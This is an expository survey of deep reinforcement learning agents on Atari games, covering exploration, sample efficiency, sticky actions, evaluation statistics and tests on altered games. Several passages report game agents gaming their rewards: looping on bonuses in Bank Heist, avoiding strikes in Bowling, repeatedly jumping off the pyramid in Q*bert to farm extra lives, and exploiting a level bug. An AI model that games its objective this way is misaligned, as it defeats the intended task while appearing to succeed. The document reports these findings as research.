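Toromanoff and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale by training a variant of Rainbow with ten parallel players instead of one, while keeping the number of network updates the same. This produced about six times as much experience, and the score rose from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders and from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix. The experiment covered only three games, but it suggests that fresh experience helps even when the network does no extra training.

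R2D2 added a recurrent memory to this design and outscored the tester in 52 games. MuZero, also from DeepMind, learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead before every move. The search needed only the reward, the value of a position and the promising moves, so the model predicted those and did not have to reproduce the screen.

MuZero had some of the highest average scores, but it learned nothing useful in a few games. It reached 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Such failures don't show in a median and can be hidden in a mean, but a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, makes them visible. The figures below come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the agent MEME.

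| Agent | Emulator frames per game | Equivalent play | Games above the tester | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 39 days | 49 | 1,006% | 89% |
| MEME | 200 million | 39 days | 54 | 848% | 98% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 6 months | 57 | 1,185% | 100% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 11 years | 51 | 2,041% | 87% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 48 years | 57 | 1,933% | 100% |

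Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to outscore the human tester in every game. It builds on R2D2 and learns 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Before each game, a selection rule picks a policy, favouring those that have scored well recently and occasionally trying the rest.

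Agent57 passed the human tester in 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. The last game it passed was Skiing, after 78 billion frames. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The only reward is a penalty for that time, given at the end. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty one minute away is discounted to almost nothing. With 0.9999, the highest that Agent57 could choose, it keeps 91% of its value. R2D2 also passed the tester in Skiing with this discount factor, but its learning then became unstable across the full set of games.

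The tester was also unusually good at Skiing. Random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so an agent must get 92% of the way from random to perfect play to reach a human-normalised score of 100%. In most other games, 100% is much easier to reach.

MEME reached the same goal of 57 games with 390 million frames, or 75 days of play, which is where the "200x" in the title comes from. The reduction in frames on individual games averaged 63-fold, ranging from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing. The most important change was to compute targets from the current network instead of a target network, which is an old copy. Using the old copy keeps learning stable but delays the effect of rewards on the network's estimates. To prevent runaway estimates, MEME skips an update if the current estimate is far from the old copy's and the update would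 push it further away.

All of these agents still learned each game separately, and training them took a lot of computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed almost a week on one graphics processor to train a Rainbow-type agent on one game, so the whole collection took about a year of processor time. This limited them to one training run for most games.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of sparse rewards

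Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN scored nothing, became the standard example of a game with sparse rewards. The player explores an underground maze. To reach the key in the first room, the character has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up. Nothing before the key earns any points, and most mistakes are fatal.

As Asada's group had found with its robot, the odds of reaching a reward by chance shrink exponentially with the number of correct choices needed. In a test task that Schaul and colleagues used, any wrong choice between two actions ends the episode, so the chance of making 20 right choices in a row at random is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The key in Montezuma's Revenge is easier to reach by chance because many different sequences of actions lead to it. Random play averaged 0.3 points in the tests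 by Bellemare and colleagues, and the key is worth 100, so random play found it about three times in 1,000 games. Even after DQN reaches the key, the rewarded step is one of a million in its memory, and the next reward is again many steps away.

Human demonstrations shorten the search. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI trained an agent from a single recorded game. The agent started playing from just before the end of the recording and, once it could match the human score from there, started a little earlier. Asada's group had taught its robot to shoot goals in much the same way. The agent reached 74,500 points, but the method needed a recording of a skilled human player and an emulator that could restart from any saved moment.

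A novelty bonus needs no recording. The agent receives

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much new situations are worth. In random network distillation, which OpenAI published in 2018, one network tries to predict the output of another network whose random weights never change. It predicts well on familiar screens and badly on new ones, so its error serves as the bonus. This agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the human reference. Agent57 combines this bonus with a second one that resets in every game, so that the agent keeps exploring rooms it has visited in earlier games.

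The bonus for new situations can lower scores when those situations don't lead towards points. In Surround, trapping the opponent scores a point but returns the game to its starting position, so an agent sees more new screens by wandering around without scoring. Never Give Up, Agent57's predecessor, played Surround about as badly as a random player. Agent57 solved this by using separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty.

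Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, repeatedly loads a saved game from a situation it has already reached and explores at random from there. It groups similar screens by shrinking them to very coarse images and keeps one saved game per group. Suppose a route has five stretches and random play gets through each once in 1,000 attempts. Starting from the beginning every time would take about $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ attempts, while saving after each stretch would take about 5,000. In a second phase, Go-Explore trains a network to follow the routes it has found, even when the game varies from run to run.

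In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, or over 650,000 when the researchers supplied information such as the room number and the character's position. Its best run scored nearly 18 million, against a human record of 1.2 million. These scores depend on searching in an emulator that has no randomness and can save and reload the game, which a robot or a human player can't do. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore wanted the same conditions in training and testing. Kapturowski and colleagues objected that Go-Explore's coarse images suit Atari in particular. Agent57 and MEME rely on neither saved games nor demonstrations, so their success in the game is better evidence of a general method, although their scores are far lower.

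### Learning from two hours of play

The Atari 100k test limits an agent to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 emulator frames, in each of 26 games. That is 1/500 of the frames DQN used for each game and about 1/195,000 of what Agent57 needed for Skiing. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 with their agent SimPLe.

SimPLe needs less real play because it also practises in a predicted version of the game. It plays the real game for a while and trains a network to predict the next screen and reward from recent screens and the chosen action. It then improves its policy using these predictions, returns to the real game for new data, and repeats the cycle. Only real steps count towards the limit, so the agent can practise for many more steps than it plays. This requires extra computation, and errors in the predictions may teach the agent the wrong behaviour. If each predicted step has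 a 99% chance of being correct, a sequence of 50 steps has only a 61% chance of being entirely correct. Such agents therefore usually practise on short sequences that start from real situations.

EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero's search to this small amount of data and was the first agent whose median score exceeded the tester's level, with a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. The Dreamer agents compress each screen into a short list of numbers, predict how this list will change, and train the policy on the predicted sequences. This takes much less computation than predicting images, but compression can lose a small ball or bullet, as it could in Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder. DIAMOND (2024) instead generates full images with a diffusion model, the type of network that GameNGen later used to simulate Doom. DIAMOND's mean score was 146%, then the best result for an agent trained entirely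 inside a world model.

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster" (2023), reached about the tester's level from little experience without a world model. It is related to Rainbow but has a much larger network, which it trains many times on each stored step. Repeated training on so little data can make a network worse at learning anything new, so BBF regularly resets some of its weights.

The next table shows how much scores improve with 25 times as much play. The scores after 400,000 frames come from *NASDAQ* (2026), those after 10 million from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the human scores from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

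| Game | DreamerV3, 400,000 frames | DreamerV3, 10 million frames | DQN, 10 million frames | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,118 | 4,838 | 925 | 7,128 |
| Amidar | 97 | 470 | 178 | 1,720 |
| Assault | 683 | 3,518 | 988 | 742 |
| Asterix | 1,062 | 7,319 | 2,381 | 8,503 |
| Bank Heist | 398 | 801 | 474 | 753 |
| Battle Zone | 20,300 | 22,599 | 3,598 | 37,188 |

In Alien and Battle Zone, DreamerV3 scored higher after two hours of play than a DQN did after 46 hours. It scored lower than the DQN in the other four games and below the human score in all six.

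As with DQN, a single game can dominate the mean. Over the first nine games in alphabetical order, DreamerV3's human-normalised scores after 400,000 frames have a mean of 106% but a median of 29%. The mean is so much higher because of Boxing, where DreamerV3 scored 82 points and the human only 12.

Newer agents also remain far below the human level in some games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) combines BBF with an ensemble, a group of networks that estimate the same values. The average score rose from 1,092 to 1,205 in Alien and from 214 to 292 in Amidar. The new scores are about 15% and 16% of the human level. In Alien, the standard deviation across the five training runs was 221, about twice the improvement.

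Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 26 games. The test measures how quickly an agent learns when rewards are easy to find, so progress on it is little evidence of progress on games with sparse rewards.

### Measured against world records

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using the human world record as the 100% mark instead of the tester's score. They found records for 58 games. On this scale, the published scores of Rainbow, then among the best agents, had a median of 4.2%. When they retrained it under stricter rules, which hid lost lives from the agent and sometimes repeated its previous action, the median fell to 2.6%. That drop was almost as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow. Without a time limit, Rainbow reached 2.8% and beat the human record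 in three games. Their improved version of Rainbow reached 3.1% and beat the record in four.

They traced the low scores to several causes:

- **Clipped rewards.** In Bowling, a perfect series of strikes earns one reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down a few at a time, because that produced more separate rewards.
- **Weak exploration.** In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the second.
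- **Missing background knowledge.** In River Raid, shooting a fuel tank earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player continue for longer. The agent didn't learn to collect the fuel and soon ran out.
- **Profitable loops.** In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same one until time ran out.

Some of these problems remain common. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), for example, still clips Atari rewards to −1, 0 or 1.

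The scores can also be wrong. The counter in Asterix returns to zero after a million points, which the emulator reports as a loss of a million. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed that an agent playing almost perfectly could therefore get any score between zero and a million, and a weaker agent could appear to beat it.

Agents have since come much closer to human world records. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, trained an agent called LBC for 1 billion frames per game. Agent57 follows one of its policies at a time, while LBC blends several into a single behaviour and learns which blends score best. LBC beat 24 of those records and had a mean human-normalised score of 10,078%.

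In July 2025, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* still listed LBC as the best agent measured against human records, on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%. LBC's mean was 77%, with each game capped at 200%, and its median was 65%. Agent57 had almost the same mean, 76%, but a median of only 44%, so LBC's lead comes from doing better in the middle of the range. In half of the games, LBC still gets no more than about two-thirds of the way from random play to the record.

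## Do high Atari scores show skill or memorised sequences?

An agent can earn a high score by reacting to the screen or by replaying a sequence of button presses that worked before. The second method, which ignores the screen, is called an open-loop policy. It worked perfectly in the original version of ALE because the games were deterministic, meaning that each game always started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result.

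People who played on the console rarely noticed that the games were deterministic. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that the console had no source of random numbers, so programmers used a formula that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number stored on the cartridge. Some games drew a number on every frame, even during the title screen, so players who waited different lengths of time before pressing start began at different points in the sequence. Other games used the player's moves as a source of chance. If a program starts on the same frame and repeats the same moves, both sources of variation disappear, and even the supposedly random enemies in River Raid behave identically every time.

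### An agent that only memorises

Some of the researchers behind ALE wrote an agent called the Brute to exploit this. It stores every game it has played in a tree, where each branching point represents the complete history of actions and observations since the start of the game. The Brute never interprets the picture, so it treats two almost identical screens as unrelated if it reached them through different histories.

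In a deterministic game, the Brute values action $a$ after history $h$ as

$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat{q}(h',b)$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed, $h'$ is the extended history, and any action it has not yet tried counts as minus infinity. After each game, the program updates these values from the last step back to the first. One visit to a branch is enough, because the result will never change. The value is also a guaranteed minimum, since the agent can always replay the best route it knows. The Brute normally follows that route and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It experiments less at points it has visited often, so most of its search goes into extending sequences that already work.

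The Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games, as Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015. The margin depends on the test. Machado and colleagues used a different procedure to compare the Brute with DQN on five games, and the Brute won only two, although an agent that learns nothing about the screen should not win any.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions, a rule by which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ for frame $t$, the game receives

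$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

ALE repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$, usually 0.25, on every emulator frame, including the frames between the agent's decisions. A new action therefore takes effect $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. At the usual setting, it takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. With a frame skip of 4, a chosen action has no effect only if ALE repeats the old one on all four frames, which happens with probability $0.25^4$, or 0.4%.

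Unlike a fixed list of actions, an agent that watches the screen can correct for such small delays. If the list contains 100 changes of action, the probability that they all take effect without delay is $0.75^{100}$, about 3 in 10 trillion. Some delays don't matter, but once one changes where something is on the screen, the remaining actions no longer fit the state of the game. The Brute has then reached a sequence of play that it has not encountered before.

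Sticky actions also let an agent cancel an action, which a random delay would not. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. An agent close to the edge can release the joystick before it lands, and the game will probably register this in time. With a random delay, the old action would continue until the delay ended.

One drawback of the rule is that it adds a little hidden information to the game, because the result of an action now depends on the previous action, which the screen may not show.

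### What happened to the Brute and DQN

Machado and colleagues trained three agents for 50 million frames at a time, both with and without sticky actions. The third agent used Sarsa with a newer set of hand-designed features called Blob-PROST. The scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky |
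|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell to roughly the level of random play in Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN's scores hardly changed, staying within the normal variation between its training runs. The Sarsa agent's scores fell by 10% to 19% in four of the games, so sticky actions may make some games slightly harder even for an agent that does not memorise.

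This is good evidence that DQN does not need a deterministic game, since it learned about as well when memorised sequences were useless. But the researchers trained a new agent for each condition, so the test doesn't show how well a DQN trained without sticky actions would play with them switched on. The levels, the enemies and their appearance also stayed the same, so an agent could still have learned responses that only work on those exact screens.

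In their study of determinism, Hausknecht and Stone tested finished agents from their group's evolutionary experiments under new conditions. One agent had evolved in deterministic games and was known to memorise. Another had evolved while taking a random action 0.5% of the time. Across 61 games, random actions at that rate ruined the memorising agent's scores. Repeating actions at random hurt it just as much but barely affected the other agent. An agent trained without randomness can therefore come to depend on its absence. DQN had some protection against this from the start, because it took some random actions in both training and testing.

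### Other ways to add chance

DeepMind's 2015 article used random no-ops, where the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it starts to play. The agent has full control afterwards, but the rest of the game is still deterministic. There are only 31 possible delays, so an agent could in principle memorise a sequence for each. In Freeway, the delay has no effect.

Results from Q\*bert suggest that no-ops can be just as ineffective there. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with two evolutionary methods and tested each network in 30 games with random no-ops. They list 12 sets of test games for Q\*bert. In nine of these, the standard deviation was zero, so the network got the same score all 30 times.

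Nair and colleagues used human starts, which place the agent at a random point from a recorded human game. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but the game is again deterministic from that point on, and Machado and colleagues expected agents like the Brute to do well under either method. Scores are also hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the 21 points possible in a full game.

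Random frame skips, an option in OpenAI's Gym, make each action last for a random number of frames. Like sticky actions, they add randomness throughout the game. But the agent can't respond to events until the action ends, and every new action takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions for these reasons, and later researchers have often done the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on altered games, combines sticky actions at a repeat probability of 0.25 with up to 30 no-ops.

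### The same agent can get different scores

Even with sticky actions, a reported score depends on when and how the researchers measured it. DeepMind reported only the best network from each DQN run, which hides instability. In Centipede, the Sarsa agent reached a high score early and then lost most of it. DQN was steadier but peaked lower, so comparing only the best networks would favour Sarsa.

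Choosing the highest of several noisy measurements also inflates the result. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 100 points and its test results vary around that with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten tests will then be about 131 on average. Testing the chosen network again removes this error, but the score still reflects the agent at its peak. Machado and colleagues recommended averaging the scores from the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points in training. By this measure, DQN had its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of 60 games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) averages the last three evaluations and notes that this should give lower scores than reporting the best network.

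Averaging scores over all of training gives a different result again, because it favours fast learning. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compares a new method with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, on 57 games with sticky actions. Averaged over all of training, one version of the new method beat PPO on 27 games and lost on 30. Over the last 100 recorded points of the same runs, it won on 34 games, lost on 22 and tied on one.

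The amount of training can be unequal too. The first ALE experiments gave every agent the same number of episodes, but good players survive longer, so an agent that improved early also got more practice. Researchers now usually measure training in frames, but their totals range from 400,000 to 200 million, and Castro cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can change with the total.

Other choices give the agent information about the game. Machado and colleagues advised against ending training episodes when the agent loses a life, because this uses game-specific knowledge and can lower the score. They also gave agents all 18 joystick actions in every game. Most researchers who use sticky actions still offer only the actions that have an effect in the game being played, according to *Deep Double Q-learning*. This should make learning easier. Tuning an agent on the test games also gives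 it information about those games.

Two programs with identical descriptions can differ. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes a pilot study that ran five DQN programs with the same settings on three Atari games. Most did worse than the version in Google's Dopamine library, with lower final scores or larger differences between runs.

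The rule for ending a test also matters for newer kinds of agents. *AtariBench* (2026) evaluates vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In the shooter Phoenix, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to avoid bombs raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4 when play continued until the game was over. The model had shifted towards staying alive, which gave it more time to score. The benchmark therefore stops every game after 30 seconds to equalise playing time, but that is too short to test whether a model would survive the later stages.

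### How many training runs are enough?

Training the same program twice can produce agents of very different quality, because chance affects the initial weights, the exploration and the game. DeepMind's original DQN results and the Rainbow results came from one training run per game. Later work typically used only three to ten runs, because five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor.

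In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained several agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in the Atari 100k test. They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs at random, treated each group as a separate published experiment, and calculated its median human-normalised score.

The medians varied so much that small studies could easily rank two agents in the wrong order. Published scores had put the agent OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Another agent, SPR, led a rival by 8 percentage points, and using five runs instead of 100 shifted SPR's expected median by 3 points. When the researchers artificially raised one set of SPR's scores, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

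Differences in evaluation protocol added to the confusion. The published result for an agent called CURL was its highest score from ten evaluations during training. The original comparison favoured CURL over DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

Since few groups can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended using confidence intervals to show the uncertainty in small samples. A program draws from the existing runs at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the overall score, and does this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They also recommended the interquartile mean over all runs, because it varies less than the median.

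Some well-known improvements look less certain once confidence intervals are considered. DQN with distributional values had about twice the published median score of the original DQN. But when Agarwal and colleagues compared it with a DQN that used Adam, a newer optimiser, over five runs per game, the confidence intervals overlapped considerably. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the optimiser.

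Rainbow's advantage over DQN is much more secure. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained both agents 100 times on each of five games with sticky actions. They rescaled each game's scores so that the minimum was 0% and the maximum was 100%. Near the end of training, the median run averaged 72% for Rainbow and 21% for DQN. Even a Rainbow run at the 5th percentile averaged 61%, compared with 32% for a DQN run at the 95th, so a few runs are enough to detect the difference.

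Both agents were still unreliable, with a gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles of 21 percentage points for Rainbow and 24 for DQN. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that confidence intervals don't show this. An interval describes how well the researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs, while the difference between a lucky and an unlucky run stays the same. That difference matters to someone who can train only one agent.

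### High scores without good play

An agent can react to the screen and score reliably without playing the game as its designers intended. Machado and colleagues warn of agents that collect small rewards in a loop and ignore the game's main goal. Toromanoff and colleagues later saw this behaviour in Bank Heist.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents to play Q\*bert with an evolution strategy, which needs no action values. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network with slightly different random changes to the weights, plays one game with each, and combines the changes from the 50 best. In one solution, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent enough points for an extra life, so it can repeat the process.

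Sticky actions would not necessarily prevent this, because the agent is responding to where the enemy is. Ending each training episode when a life is lost probably would, because the agent could no longer learn that dying can raise its score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let episodes continue after a lost life so that the agent could find strategies spanning several lives.

Another solution used a bug in the game. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped around seemingly at random until the platforms began to blink. The game then did not move on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. The researchers did not know why. The trick depended on the starting conditions, and the same network scored close to a million in only eight of its 30 test games, with low scores in the other 22. Its average was still 263,242, almost 20 times that of DeepMind's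 human tester.

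## Do trained agents cope when the game is changed?

Researchers usually test an Atari agent on the game it trained on, with the same levels, colours and rules, so a high score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle situations it never met in training. Sticky actions, which make the game occasionally repeat the previous action, keep an agent from relying on a memorised sequence of button presses, but the enemies, walls and colours stay the same. To test how agents handle changes to the game itself, researchers train an agent on the ordinary game, then test it on an altered version without further training.

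Changing a game's appearance, such as the colour of the cars in Freeway, leaves the best actions the same. Changing the layout, by moving objects or walls, means the agent has to use familiar skills in new places. Changing the rules, such as how objects behave or what earns points, may require a new strategy. Changing the timing, by altering the speed or adding a delay, matters most in games that need precise movements.

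### Shifted paddles and filled-in lines

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an A3C agent on standard Breakout, then tested it on three altered versions. A3C averaged 0.6 points when the paddle was raised by a few pixels, 9.6 when a wall was added in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 when the bricks were replaced with a small group that reappeared somewhere else after each hit. Their own system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 on the same three versions, compared with 36.3 in the standard game.

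A Schema Network learns the rules of the game instead of a policy. Each rule, or schema, lists conditions on an object, its surroundings and sometimes the agent's action. If all the conditions hold, the rule predicts one fact about the next step, such as the ball's new position or a reward. The network predicts a fact if at least one rule for it applies:

$$\hat{y} = \bigvee_k \; \bigwedge_{i \in S_k} x_i$$

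Here $x_i$ is a condition that is either true or false, $S_k$ is the set of conditions in rule $k$, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The program chooses its actions by looking for the earliest reward it might reach and working backwards to a sequence of moves that would produce it. The rules refer to an object's immediate neighbourhood, so "a ball that meets the paddle bounces" still holds when the paddle is a few pixels higher.

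The comparison with A3C is less clear than it looks from the scores. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of DQN's usual training, and the results table has no score for it in standard Breakout. The points it lost because of the changes therefore can't be separated from those it lost because it had never learned to play well. Schema Networks also did not learn from pixels, because a separate program supplied the objects and labelled their parts.

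In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a fully trained agent on their own rebuilt version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by walking along every line of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agent was a DQN with double Q-learning, prioritised replay and a newer network design. The rebuilt game could start in situations that look reasonable but are impossible in the ordinary game. In one example, the only change was that one line was already filled in at the start. This put the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

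The group also added a line, removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, or started the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with filled-in lines and new starting positions, where it mostly stood still and sometimes died without completing a line. Its value estimates were also consistently too high in these situations, but about right on average in the ordinary game.

Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered version to check whether the changes had simply made the game harder. In four of the five, these agents earned between 74% and 94% of the ordinary reward, so a DQN could learn to play them. In the fifth, which had fewer enemies, the new agent earned only 14%. The original agent had always started in the same place in a deterministic game, which probably made it more fragile than one trained with sticky actions.

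### The console's own game modes

Researchers who invent their own changes to a game can, even unintentionally, choose ones that suit their argument. The modes and difficulty settings built into many Atari cartridges avoid this problem because the original designers added them to entertain players. ALE offers 414 such versions of 48 games.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on nine others. They also tried regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to fit the details of its training data. One of their two methods was dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them. The other adds a penalty for large weights to the training error:

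$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta \rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$, here 0.0001, sets the strength of the penalty. The fine-tuned agents in the last column began with the regularised network and then practised the new version for another 50 million frames.

| Altered version | DQN trained on the default | With regularisation | DQN trained on this version | Regularised, then fine-tuned |
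|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, heavier and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, the same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| Hero, starting at a later level | 34 | 30 | 326 | 211 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
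| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, invisible enemies | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

DQN scored 31.4 in default Freeway but half as much when some cars changed speed. In heavier traffic it almost never reached the other side, although repeating the best single action throughout would have scored 5.0. When Farebrother and colleagues tested the network at intervals during its training on the default game, its score in the two versions with heavier traffic first rose and then fell. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network gets better on its training data and worse on other data.

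Regularisation raised the score in seven of the nine versions, but rarely by much. Even after an apparently large improvement, the scores in heavy Freeway traffic were 5.8 and 4.4, not far above the 5.0 and 4.2 for repeating one action. Farebrother and colleagues had also chosen the regularisation settings using Freeway, so the result there is not an independent test.

Regularisation was more useful as preparation for further training. After fine-tuning, the regularised networks beat networks trained from scratch in eight of the nine versions. They had twice as much training in total, but this does not explain the result in heavy Freeway traffic, where DQN trained from scratch reached only 7.5 after 100 million frames. In the level-5 version of Hero, by contrast, 100 million frames from scratch gave a better score, 5,027. Training on the default game can therefore help a network learn a related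 version, even if it plays that version badly at first.

### Changes that make the game easier

A low score on a harder version of a game is hard to interpret, because a person might score lower too. Versions that are easier than the original, or no harder, avoid this problem. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced both easier and harder versions of Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, setting the ten bytes that hold the cars' colours to zero turns every car black. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 HackAtari had more than 224 variations of more than 33 games.

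*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests six kinds of agent on 17 games, concentrating on variations that should be no harder than the original game. Most of the agents had trained on the original for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The table shows DQN and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many games in parallel. IMPALA used a more complex network in these tests.

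| Change | DQN, ordinary | DQN, changed | IMPALA, ordinary | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player is red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 3,652 | 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
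| Pong: the opponent stops after hitting the ball | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |

In Freeway, DQN never got the chicken across a road of parked cars, even though crossing required no timing. IMPALA did slightly better with parked cars than in ordinary traffic, so training on moving cars does not always cause this failure. But even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's varied training data and smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test these explanations separately.

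Colour changes can put agents at a disadvantage to people, because the agents receive greyscale images, in which an object that stands out in colour may have almost the same brightness as its background. But moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels does not make them harder to see, and DQN still lost almost nine-tenths of its score.

To compare games with different scales, the study calculates the relative change in each agent's lead over random play:

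$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(S_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{\left|S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}\right|}$$

$S$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each measured in the modified and original games. A value of −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the modified game. Random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, so DQN's lead over it falls from 39 points in the original to 5 in the modified version, a change of about −87%.

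For the human comparison, the researchers recruited people online, and they report the number of participants as both 128 and 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary version for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's average score was higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but also made robberies more valuable. It fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though the agents lost a larger share of their score there.

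The order of play probably raised the human scores, since everyone had more practice by the time they reached the altered game. People could also keep learning during the last 15 minutes, while the agents' weights no longer changed. These advantages might explain a moderate improvement in the human scores, but they do not explain why DQN failed to cross a road with no moving cars.

### The shortcut in Pong

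Researchers have a good explanation for why the agents fail in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and do well without relying much on the ball itself.

Earlier work by Delfosse's group had found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour, the agents could no longer catch the ball. HackAtari's version of this change, Lazy Enemy, keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position while the ball travels towards the agent. The opponent moves again once the agent has returned the ball. The ball behaves normally throughout, so a player who watches it needs no new skill.

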